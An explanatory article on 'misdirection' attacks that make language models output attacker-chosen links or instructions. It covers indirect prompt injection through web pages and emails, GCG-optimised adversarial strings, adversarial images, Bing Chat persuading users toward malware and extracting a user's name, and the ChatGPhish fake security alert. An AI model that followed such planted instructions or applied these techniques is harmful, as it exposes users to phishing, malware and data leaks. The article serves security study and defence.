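# Misdirection attacks: making language models give out malicious links and instructions

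## What a misdirection attack is

A misdirection attack makes a language model output a link or instruction chosen by the attacker, for a person or another system to act on. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu et al., 2024) gives an early example. A user who does not read Chinese pastes some Chinese characters into a chatbot and asks for a translation. The chatbot replies with a web address that the attacker chose beforehand. The characters are meaningless in Chinese. A search program tried many sequences and selected this one because it made the model output that address.

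The user in this story is using the chatbot in an ordinary way, to translate foreign text. Geiping and colleagues left open whether people would click on a stray link in the answer. They worried that users often treat a chatbot's answers as reliable, which an attacker can exploit.

The model they attacked, Llama 2, dates from 2023 and is now outdated. But widely used models still do not reliably separate instructions from data, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that comes with a collection of more than 440,000 attack texts.

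### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer sequence until the answer is complete. The initial sequence is the prompt. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

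In a finished product the user writes only part of the prompt. The company that runs the application usually puts its own instructions at the front, for instance that the model is a car dealer's assistant and must not promise refunds. These instructions are the system prompt. The user's message follows, and the application may then add material that neither party wrote, such as documents, web pages, emails or the results of a search. Damianakis and Psounis write the whole context as

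$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the added data. Developers intend the model to follow *s* and *u* and to treat *d* purely as material to work on.

That division is part of the application's design, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different weight, but nothing outside the model enforces the difference. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the model as settling conflicts between instructions by learned heuristics, without hard constraints.

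Databases once had a problem that looks similar, in which an attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

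The learned separation can also fail in ways a human reader would not expect, because the style of a passage, and not only its position, affects how much weight the model gives its commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, describes research on attack texts that imitate the style of a particular role in the conversation. When the researchers reworded the texts slightly to look less like that role's usual output, without changing the meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

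### Prompt injection and agents

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this single stream by getting text into the prompt that overrides what the operator or the user asked for. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model follows it as though the recruiter had written it.

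In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in the message that someone types or pastes into the model. In indirect prompt injection, they are in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, as in the CV. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Until then, most researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user.

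Pasted text is hard to classify under this scheme. The Chinese characters arrive in the user's own message, which makes the injection direct, but the user is the victim. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by who carries them out. An attack is direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when a third party acts through material that the model takes in. Greshake and colleagues likewise list text that a user copies from an attacker's website among the routes for indirect injection. Sorting by channel has a practical advantage, because an application can identify the channel but usually not the writer. But the channel does not determine how much the model should trust the text. The user wants the passage translated and has not vouched for anything in it. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compile from AI companies' documents, an end user's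 message has medium authority, while text quoted inside that message has none, the same as a web page.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, again put prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications. The ranking rests more on practitioners' judgement than on a count of victims, as the headline indicates. However, Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or roughly one per hundred thousand addresses.

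The effect of an injection depends on what happens to the model's output. In a chatbot, a person reads it. An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Software around the model carries out each call and adds the result to the next prompt. Each result can therefore contain new injected text, and the model's output can take effect before anyone sees it.

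### The four parts

Geiping and colleagues describe misdirection attacks as those in which "an LLM outputs URLs or malicious instructions to a user or LLM" (large language model). A misdirection attack has four parts: the output, its recipient, the person who wanted that output, and the way that person influenced the model. The description covers only the first two, but the last two are needed to tell an attack from an accident.

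The attacker is whoever chose the output. The carrier is whatever brings the attacker's influence to the model, such as pasted text, a web page, an email, an image or training data. The target output is the link, command or statement the attacker wants the model to produce. The recipient is the person, model or tool that receives this output and may act on it. In the translation example, the attacker is whoever composed the characters, the carrier is the pasted passage, the target output is the web address, and the recipient is the user. In the recruiter's case, the attacker is the candidate, the carrier is the CV, the target output is a favourable verdict, and the recipient is the recruiter or the software that sends out invitations.

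An attacker can misdirect a model without using a prompt. NIST describes attackers who tamper with training data so that a model that suggests code to programmers recommends insecure code. These attackers never interfere with the conversation in which the harm occurs. The term "misdirection" therefore describes an attacker's goal rather than a subtype of prompt injection, which is one way to achieve that goal.

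The attacker also does not have to dictate every word, only where the user should end up. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests on Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 search chatbot, the injected text instructed the model to convince the user that they had won a gift card and must verify their account to claim it. The text did not specify how to convince the user, and the model added on its own that the offer was valid only for a limited time.

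Security researchers use the word coercion for making a model produce an output that its developer or operator did not intend. Every misdirection attack involves coercion, but coercion harms nobody until a recipient acts on the output. The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack reaches its stated goal. That goal may be for the link to appear in the answer or for an agent to open it. A rate that only counts whether the link appears does not measure how many people would click it.

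It also matters whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective. If independent attempts succeeded at that rate, fifty attempts would have about a 64% chance of including at least one success. Geiping and colleagues use the same term for the overlap between the model's answer and the target text, averaged over 50 answers. On that measure, 60% can mean that every answer contained 60% of the target. This is a poor guide for links, because an address with one wrong letter leads to the wrong place or doesn't work.

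### Neighbouring attacks

NIST sorts attacks on generative models by whether they damage the integrity of the output, the availability of the service, the privacy of data, or the restrictions that prevent misuse. Misdirection belongs under integrity, and NIST's examples of integrity attacks include sending people to fake login pages.

| Case | What the attacker wants | What happens to the output | NIST category |
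|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirection | A chosen link, command or statement | A recipient acts on it | Integrity |
| Jailbreaking | Content that the model should refuse | The attacker keeps or uses it | Misuse |
| Extraction of hidden text | The system prompt or other concealed text | The attacker reads it | Privacy |
| Denial of service | Delay, cost or failure | Its content hardly matters | Availability |
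| Exfiltration | Private data | It carries the data to the attacker | Privacy |
| Phishing written with a model's help | A persuasive message | The attacker sends it to victims | Misuse, if the model should have refused |
| Honest error | No attacker | A user may rely on it | None |

Jailbreaking is the attack most often confused with prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse, and prompt injection by its method, which is to override a trusted instruction. The two overlap, but an attack can be one without being the other. For example, making a support bot recommend a competitor is prompt injection even though it breaks no safety rule, while tricking a model with no system prompt into giving dangerous advice is a jailbreak that overrides nobody's instruction. The attacker usually differs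 too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the jailbreaker as typically the user, who controls the model's input directly.

The target output of a misdirection attack can look entirely harmless. A web address contains nothing for a model to refuse unless the model can identify where it leads, so even a model that is very hard to jailbreak may give out a malicious link. Attackers can also use a jailbreak as one step towards misdirection. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but followed such prompts when they came from a web page.

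Extraction and denial of service are easier to tell apart from misdirection, and Geiping and colleagues treated them as separate categories. One of their extraction attacks made Llama 2 repeat system prompts it had been told to keep secret, scoring 90.4% on their overlap measure. Their denial-of-service attack lengthened the average answer from 128 tokens to 6,019, most of it gibberish. It did its damage by using up computing time, so nobody had to believe or follow the text.

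In a misdirection attack, a victim asks their own assistant a question and receives a malicious link in the answer. This differs from a criminal asking a model to draft a phishing email, where the model does what its user wants and the victim receives the message from a stranger. Greshake and colleagues suggest that people may trust an assistant's answer more than a phishing email.

### Hard cases

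If a user asks a chatbot where to log in to a bank, and the chatbot invents an address that does not belong to the bank, the error is not a misdirection attack. Nobody planted the address, so there is no attacker and no carrier. This is true even if a criminal later notices that the model tends to give this address and registers it, because the criminal profits from the output without having caused it. The user may lose just as much money as in an attack, but the distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing here, while a check on the address before it opens would help in both situations. If someone publishes pages so that models will pick up a false address and repeat it, those pages are a carrier and the case counts as an attack.

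A customer who talks a shop's bot into a refund reverses the usual roles, since the user is the attacker and the operator is the victim. Geiping and colleagues count such a case as misdirection. In their example, a car dealer's system prompt forbids refunds and declares the bot's answers legally binding, and a garbled string in the customer's message makes the model promise a refund anyway. The promise is the target output, and its recipient is the dealer, who has to honour it, or a payment system that carries it out. The case counts as misdirection only if the promise has some effect, because a promise that binds nobody and triggers nothing has no recipient.

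Attackers can use images to leak a user's private data. When an application renders a model's text, it turns the text into what the user sees, including clickable links and pictures. To show a picture, the application fetches it from the address in the text. Hidden text in an email might make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with a piece of the user's private data. When the application fetches the picture, it sends the data to that server without the user clicking on anything.

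This is exfiltration, and NIST lists image rendering among the ways to leak data. It is also misdirection, with the application as the recipient. The attacker cannot know the full address in advance, because it will contain the private data, but choosing the server and the form of the address is enough. A user who asks for the system prompt and reads it on the screen has only carried out an extraction, since no one else acts on the output.

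Greshake and colleagues also made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly without specifying what the wrong summary should say. That attack has an attacker, a carrier and a reader whom it may mislead, but it has no target output, so it is sabotage of the answer. It would have been a misdirection attack if the injected text had dictated a particular false claim for the reader to act on.

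## Forcing a chosen output with optimised text or images

The program that produced the Chinese characters in the translation example started from a web address and searched for text that would make Llama 2 output that address. The same method works for any target output whose probability the attacker can compute, and the attacker can search for an image instead of text.

### The search as a minimisation problem

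Geiping and colleagues split the sequence that the model processes into four consecutive pieces. The context before the attack, $c_S$, contains the system prompt, the marker that opens the user's turn, and the user's request for a translation. Next come the attack tokens $x$, which the search can change (256 of them in this example). The context after the attack, $c_E$, contains only the marker that opens the model's answer. The target $t$, here the web address, comes last. The attacker looks for the tokens

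$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x \in X} \; \mathbb{E}_{c_S, c_E, t}\left[\mathcal{L}(c_S \oplus x \oplus c_E \oplus t)\right]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the pieces, and $X$ limits which tokens the search may use, for instance only Chinese characters. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the target becomes more likely. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the contexts and targets the attack must handle. The translation example has only one of each, so it needs no averaging. An attacker who cannot predict the user's wording would average over many possible requests and look for one string that works with all of them.

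The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. For a target of $m$ tokens, that is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid c_S, x, c_E, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how unlikely the model is to produce one token of the target, given the earlier ones. The program supplies those earlier tokens itself, so it can compute every term in a single run of the model.

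Suppose the target is an address of 12 tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.01 before the attack. The loss is then −12 × ln 0.01, or about 55.3, and the chance that the whole address appears is one in 10²⁴. If the search raises the probability to 0.98 per token, the loss falls to 0.24 and the full address appears about 78% of the time. The other 22% of answers contain at least one wrong token, which usually ruins a link. To get the whole address right 99% of the time, the attacker needs about 0.9992 per token. These figures assume that the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. If an application always takes the most likely token instead, 0.98 per token is enough to produce the address every time.

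### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Finding good attack tokens is hard because tokens are discrete, with no values in between. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings. Even testing every way to change one token in a single string would take about 640,000 runs of the model for one small improvement.

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) cuts this number down. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it, and Geiping and colleagues used it for most of their attacks. With the settings that Zou and colleagues chose, it works like this:

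1. Start with a string of 20 placeholder tokens and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the attack tokens. The program represents each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if any other entry took over.
3. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
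4. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and compute the true loss for each.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then return to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

Step 4 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large one. Gradient estimates are good enough to shortlist replacements but not to choose the best one.

The choice of position also matters. An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared it with GCG, giving both methods the same number of loss computations per round. They tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, output particular harmful sentences averaging 16 tokens, and counted only exact matches. AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the sentences and GCG for 88%. On the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, GCG succeeded for 57%.

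Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG is a white-box attack. But the attacker needs the weights only during the search. Afterwards, anyone can paste the string into a prompt for any copy of the model.

Most research on GCG concerns jailbreaking, where the target is just the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", and the model supplies the rest. Attackers normally place the optimised tokens after the harmful request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats their position as a choice, so they can also go before the request.

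### What Geiping and colleagues forced models to say

Geiping and colleagues worked mainly with the 7B chat version of Llama 2, which was small enough to attack quickly and had gone through extensive safety training. They ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 rounds with 512 candidates per round, so one string took up to 1.5 million loss computations. Success again means overlap with the target, averaged over 50 answers. The results are now historical, since all the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

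The simplest test used a meaningless target, a sequence of 15 digits. Without an attack, the model had a 0% chance of answering with these digits. With 256 attack tokens it gave them every time, and so did the 70B version of Llama 2. The success rate was still 100% when the search could use only tokens without letters, or only tokens outside the Latin alphabet, but it fell to 31% when the search could use only 94 single characters.

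For the translation example, the search could use 700 Chinese tokens from the vocabulary of 32,000. The first address that Geiping and colleagues forced belonged to a video that was probably in Llama 2's training data, so the characters might only have made the model repeat an address it had memorised. They therefore repeated the attack with an address that was new to the model, and it succeeded 100% of the time. The characters must have carried enough information to specify the address, although they looked nothing like one. One search, on Vicuna-7B, never found a working string. The user's question stayed the same throughout, so the 100% success rate applies to only one way of asking for a translation.

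The refund attack tried to make the model promise a complete refund and then ask for the customer's bank details. A string of 64 tokens reached 100% on the 7B model, even though its system prompt repeatedly ruled out refunds. Attacks scored lower on other models, at about 80% on InternLM-20B and 41% on the 70B version of Llama 2. These lower scores do not show that size protects a model, because the 70B model failed the number test completely. The 41% is an average overlap with the target text, so it does not measure how many customers would have received a usable promise.

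An attacker can also fix one part of the output and let another part vary. Geiping and colleagues optimised a string that made the model write a command for an imaginary email tool, with the secret system prompt as the body of the message. This attack scored 54.7%, compared with 90.4% for the simpler attack that only made the model repeat the system prompt.

### What the strings have in common

The successful strings look like gibberish, but Geiping and colleagues found recurring patterns in them, most commonly imitation of computer code. A string might resemble a command that defines or rewrites a phrase, and the model's answer then reads like the command's output. Language models learn from large amounts of code, where commands determine the output and the rules of polite conversation do not apply.

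Other strings make it unclear where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some contain fragments that resemble the markers between turns. Others leave a bracket open, and the model begins its answer by completing the bracketed text, as if it were still finishing the user's message. The answer often returns to normal after the closing bracket.

Many strings also switch between languages or contain broken commands to write something or to say yes. The refund strings are full of invented people who seem to vouch for the request. Some strings include glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in the training text and can set off strange behaviour. Testers had already found several of these tricks by hand, and the search found them guided only by the loss.

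An attack can work without any of these patterns. Strings made only of punctuation or non-Latin characters also worked, and banning code-like tokens made system prompts harder, but not impossible, to extract. A filter that looks for code in a pasted passage would therefore catch only some of these attacks.

Geiping and colleagues also describe where the search failed:

- It struggled when it had very few tokens to work with. Llama 2's vocabulary has only 64 tokens that print as invisible characters, and the search could not build realistic attacks from them. This matters for misdirection, because a victim would not notice an invisible string.
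- Some sequences of tokens change when software converts them to text and back, so a string that works inside the search program may fail after someone copies and pastes it. Restricting the search to ordinary keyboard characters reduces this problem.
- A badly chosen loss produces the wrong behaviour. When the researchers penalised a list of standard refusals, Llama 2 refused in Shakespearean English, which was not on the list.
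- The model sometimes recovers. After producing the target, it may comment on it or object to it, which could warn a user.

They did not attack any commercial service, and they left defences out of their experiments.

### How long an attack has to be

Geiping and colleagues repeated the number test with targets and attack strings of different lengths, and found that the number of attack tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the length of the target. It may rise faster, but GCG involves a lot of chance and the data were too noisy to tell. Long targets are possible, and one very long attack string made the 7B model recite the abstract of the researchers' own paper with 62% overlap.

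They presented the length results as support for a theorem that Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. People often summarise it by saying that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability, but the theorem has narrower premises.

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then assume that the model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

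$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad component can be tiny but must be above zero. The bad component must also stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt whatsoever. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence must on average have a log-probability under $\mathbb{P}_-$ that exceeds its log-probability under $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than $\beta$. If all this holds, then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

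$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof resembles updating on evidence. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$. The odds start very low when $\alpha$ is small, but they grow exponentially, so a few sentences are enough. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. Even at 18, the bad component has a weight of only one in 66 million. Yet with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula yields prompts of two to seven sentences. In their experiment, the 13B chat version of Llama 2 lost its trained agreeableness after about three sentences.

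If the premises hold, training that only makes a behaviour rarer gives little protection. If the behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer, the attacker's prompt needs 6.9/$\beta$ more sentences, which is less than one and a half when $\beta$ is 5. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. A protective system prompt helps more, because under some further assumptions the attack has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. A strict limit on the length of the user's message could in principle block the attack.

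The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component, and nobody knows how to separate that component from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model, fine-tuned to behave badly, in place of that component. This worked, so prompts for a broad trait like disagreeableness are not hard to produce.

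The theorem applies less naturally to a web address. Its premises would require a component of the model that keeps producing this particular address after any prompt, and it is hard to see where such a component would come from if the attacker registered the address last week. The minute probability that a model normally gives any string of tokens is not enough. The evidence that attackers can force an address therefore comes from experiments. The formula still suggests why longer targets might need longer attacks. If $\alpha$ stood for the probability of the target before the attack, $\log(1/\alpha)$ would be the initial loss, 55.3 in the example above, which grows with every token in the address.

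A failed search does not prove that no working string exists. GCG found none for 43% of the sentences that Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 produce, but a better search program might have found some.

### Images

GCG has to do much of its work because tokens are discrete. Images avoid this problem because a very slight change in a pixel's brightness changes the loss only very slightly. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, converts an image into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the text tokens. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and adjust them directly.

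Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) did this to LLaVA, an open model built on the 13B version of Llama 2, in *Image Hijacks*. They optimised a single image to make the model respond to 52,000 different instructions with the same sentence, which told the user to download a guide from a malicious site. They then tested the image on 1,000 new instructions and counted an answer as a success only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

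The attack's success depended on how far it could change the image's colour values, which run from 0 to 255. With a limit of 2, it never worked. With a limit of 4 it succeeded for 94% of the new instructions, and with a limit of 8 for 99%, although people can barely see such changes. An attacker who controls only part of the image, such as an advertisement on a web page, can also succeed. A patch covering 7% of the image succeeded for 95% when its position was fixed, but had to cover about half the image when its position varied.

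Bailey and colleagues also used GCG to find 32 text tokens for the same task, and these produced an exact match only 13.5% of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 100% that Geiping and colleagues reported for their Chinese characters, because the 32 tokens had to work after any instruction, while the 256 Chinese tokens followed one fixed request. Most of the answers that failed the exact-match test still contained the target sentence, followed by some stray text, so a user would have seen the link.

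*Image Hijacks* also includes an attack that plants a false belief, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researchers optimised the image to have the same effect as a written instruction, rather than to produce one fixed sentence. The model then gave consistent answers to related questions, such as naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. The attack succeeded on 85% of test questions when the image could change without limit, but on only 10% when no colour value could change by more than 16. At the same limit, the paper's other three kinds of attack, including the malicious download, each had a success rate of at least 90%.

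Later attacks work on newer open models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tried to force each of ten target sentences with every combination of five questions and ten pictures, for a total of 500 cases. They succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the question and which of four models they attacked. Standard gradient descent had not given them precise control over LLaVA, so they switched to a smoother optimisation method.

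An image optimised for one question can fail when paired with another. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such images with different questions. They noticed that an attack still worked when the model gave most of its attention to the image while writing its answer. (Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.) They therefore added a penalty to the loss for too much attention to the text relative to the image. The table compares their attack with the 2025 one.

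| Model | 2025 attack, original question | 2025 attack, unrelated question | *Attention Hijacking*, original question | *Attention Hijacking*, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.8% | 8.6% | 98.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.6% | 0.3% | 88.0% | 66.2% |

The columns for unrelated questions are more informative about misdirection attacks, because an attacker who plants an image on a website doesn't know what the user will ask about it. Bailey and colleagues addressed the same problem by including thousands of instructions in the search.

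### Disrupting an answer and controlling it

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that published success rates for image attacks often mix up changing the model's answer in some way with making the answer contain what the attacker wanted. They scored the two separately for 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a clean picture and one to the altered version. Their seven targets included a web address, an email address and a request for a card number.

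The altered picture disrupted 66.4% of the answers. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target, and only two (0.030%) contained the target itself. In both, the target was the web address and the picture was a screenshot of computer code. Near misses were more common. For instance, a model might give a made-up email address instead of the attacker's. That would be useless to the attacker, but an evaluation that only measured whether the answer had changed would count it as a success.

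*Image Hijacks* counted only exact matches and still reported a success rate close to 100%. The figures here are much lower because Liu and Lao made their pictures differently. Bailey and colleagues optimised the final picture directly. Liu and Lao optimised an abstract image that encoded the target, then used a separate, ready-made network to turn it into faint noise, which they added to ordinary photographs. That network had learned to transfer the general content of an image and lost most of the exact wording. *VisInject* therefore shows how badly one convenient shortcut performs, but gives little evidence about the best an attacker could do.

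The altered pictures changed nearly every answer from three of the four models, but none of the 2,205 answers from the fourth, BLIP-2. BLIP-2 compresses each picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, which may remove the noise. The network that generated the noise may also have been unsuited to BLIP-2. Liu and Lao did not test which explanation was correct.

### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

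In all the successful attacks described so far, the attacker had the target model's weights. This is realistic for attacks on the many companies that build on open models, since anyone can download those weights. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to optimise against open models and hope that the result also works on the closed one.

Text attacks did transfer between models in 2023. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that worked on several open models at once, then tried them on commercial models with 388 new harmful requests. At least one of their strings worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, as the string became too closely fitted to the open models.

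These numbers come from jailbreaks of models that are now obsolete, and they probably overstate how well a forced link would transfer to other models. In a jailbreak, the request is in plain language and the optimised string only has to make the model comply instead of refusing, but a string that encodes a web address has to make a different model produce the same dozen tokens in the same order.

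Bailey and colleagues found that optimised images also failed to transfer between models. An image optimised against LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, and one optimised against BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. They then optimised one image against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the target's tokens still had a probability of at most about 5% on average, far too low for the model to produce a whole sentence of the target.

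There is much less evidence on closed models. Liu and Lao uploaded their most successful picture, the code screenshot, to GPT-4o. Its reply described the image as distorted, transcribed the code correctly and did not include the attacker's address. They tried this once, by hand, and did not keep the transcript. The attacks from 2025 and 2026 in the table above all used the weights of open models, the newest of which dates from around the start of 2025. These attacks show that an attacker with the weights can still force a model to output a chosen sentence, but they do not show whether an optimised string or image could make the leading closed models of late 2026 output a chosen link.

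An attacker may not need optimised text or images. Optimisation is useful when the attacker has to hide the address, as with the Chinese characters. An attacker who controls a web page or an email can write the address there in ordinary words, with an instruction to pass it on.

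## Hidden instructions that put links into an assistant's answer

An attacker who writes instructions in ordinary words needs no search program and no access to the model's weights. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with Bing Chat, which users of Microsoft's Edge browser could open in a sidebar to ask questions about the page on the screen. The researchers put their instructions in an HTML comment, a part of a page's source code that browsers do not display. Bing Chat read the comment and gave out the attacker's link in its answers.

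An attack of this kind takes six steps to get from the planted instruction to a click:

1. The attacker places the instruction in a web page, email or document that the victim may show to an assistant.
2. The victim asks for something ordinary, usually a summary.
3. The application extracts the text and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model follows the instruction and writes the link into its answer.
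5. The application renders the answer.
6. The victim clicks.

Any of these steps can fail. At step 3, for example, an application may discard comments and invisible text before the model receives anything. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that hidden text in an email reaches the model only if the tool extracts it.

### Malicious links among genuine ones

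Greshake and colleagues tried two ways of sending Bing Chat's users to a page with malware. In one, the hidden instruction was to convince the user to follow a link. Bing Chat described the link as an urgent security update for the Edge browser that would protect the user from hackers. Like the deadline in the gift-card test, this is a standard scammer's trick that the model used without being told to.

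In the other, the instruction made Bing Chat add the link to an otherwise normal answer, as a suggestion for further reading. Greshake and colleagues thought this was arguably more dangerous, because Bing Chat's ordinary answers contained links in the same format. A pushy message about a browser update might make a careful user suspicious, but a user who is already opening the references in an answer has no particular reason to distrust the false one.

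Another test used a link to steal personal information. Bing Chat was given a hidden instruction to find out the user's real name. The researchers played a journalist who asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the journalist's plans, their work, and whether they wrote under their own name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website that matched the user's interests. The address ended with the name spelled backwards, so clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker's page. The hidden instruction was to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it did not suggest any topic or technique.

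One hidden instruction can affect a whole conversation. In most of the tests, the model kept following it until the session ended, even when the user moved on to other questions.

The instruction on the page can also be very short. Greshake and colleagues built chat applications on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and supplied them with prepared search results. In one test, a brief comment in a mock Wikipedia article about Albert Einstein made the model look up a second page, which contained much longer instructions. The user would never have opened that page, so the attacker didn't need to disguise it.

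Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure a success rate. They explained that a rate would depend on what users ask, how the model's answers vary from one run to the next, and whether the model stays convincing over several turns. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, but in some answers the model made claims that few people would believe or promoted links too blatantly. The researchers kept the pages for the Bing Chat tests on their own computers, so the tests do not show whether Bing's search engine would have found a poisoned page and passed it to the chatbot.

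### The model's words and the rendered answer

A language model produces plain text. It writes a link in Markdown as a label in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets. Adding an exclamation mark in front makes it a picture instead. The application then renders this notation, so the success of an attack depends on how the application handles the model's text as well as on whether the attacker can control that text.

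| What the model writes | If the application shows plain text | If the application renders it |
|---|---|---|
| A link with a label | The user sees the address and has to copy it | The user sees only the label and can click on it |
| The address of a picture | A line of text with no effect | The application fetches the picture from the attacker's server |
| The address of a picture of a QR code | A line of text with no effect | The user sees a code to scan with a phone |
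| A false security alert | A few odd sentences in the answer | A formatted notice with a working link |
| A phone number, bank account or command | The user can act on it | The user can act on it |

Rendering makes the first four kinds of output much more useful to an attacker. Greshake and colleagues had already noted that a Markdown link can hide a suspicious address behind an innocent label. Rendering makes almost no difference to the last row, because a user can dial a wrong phone number for a bank just as easily from a plain-text summary. An application cannot render a link the model did not write, so even a carelessly designed application is harmless if the model ignores the planted instruction.

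### ChatGPhish

In May 2026, a case involving ChatGPT drew attention to the rendering step. *ChatGPhish* (Ahmeti, 2026) describes an attack that begins on a page such as a README, the introductory document of a software project. Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security company Permiso, added text to the end of the page, opened it in Firefox, and used a function that sends the current page to ChatGPT for a summary.

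The added text contained instructions for ChatGPT to summarise the page normally and then add a notice that someone had connected a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. ChatGPT did both, so the user got the genuine summary they had asked for, followed by what looked like a routine security alert from OpenAI. The link in the alert led to the attacker's site.

The demonstration used Firefox, but Ahmeti stresses that the browser is not at fault and that the same risk exists wherever an assistant summarises pages and displays their links and pictures without showing where they came from.

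He found four ways to exploit the display:

- ChatGPT showed links from the page as clickable links in its own answer. No label told the user that they came from someone else's page.
- Attackers could imitate the formatting and tone of a system message, as in the false alert.
- ChatGPT fetched pictures automatically. The attacker's server then received the user's IP address, some details of their browser and the exact time, all without a click.
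- One of those pictures could be a QR code. A user who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone.

The image requests leak less than the exfiltration described earlier, in which the model writes private data into the URL. The attacker learns about the connection, including that someone at a certain IP address has just had ChatGPT process the page, but doesn't learn what the user has been discussing.

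The QR code gets around protections on the user's computer. There, the user can hover over a link to see its real address, a company can block known malicious sites, and a password manager will not fill in a password on an unfamiliar domain. Ahmeti notes that none of these checks apply when the user opens the address on another device. A phone may have its own protections, but an employer often has less control over it.

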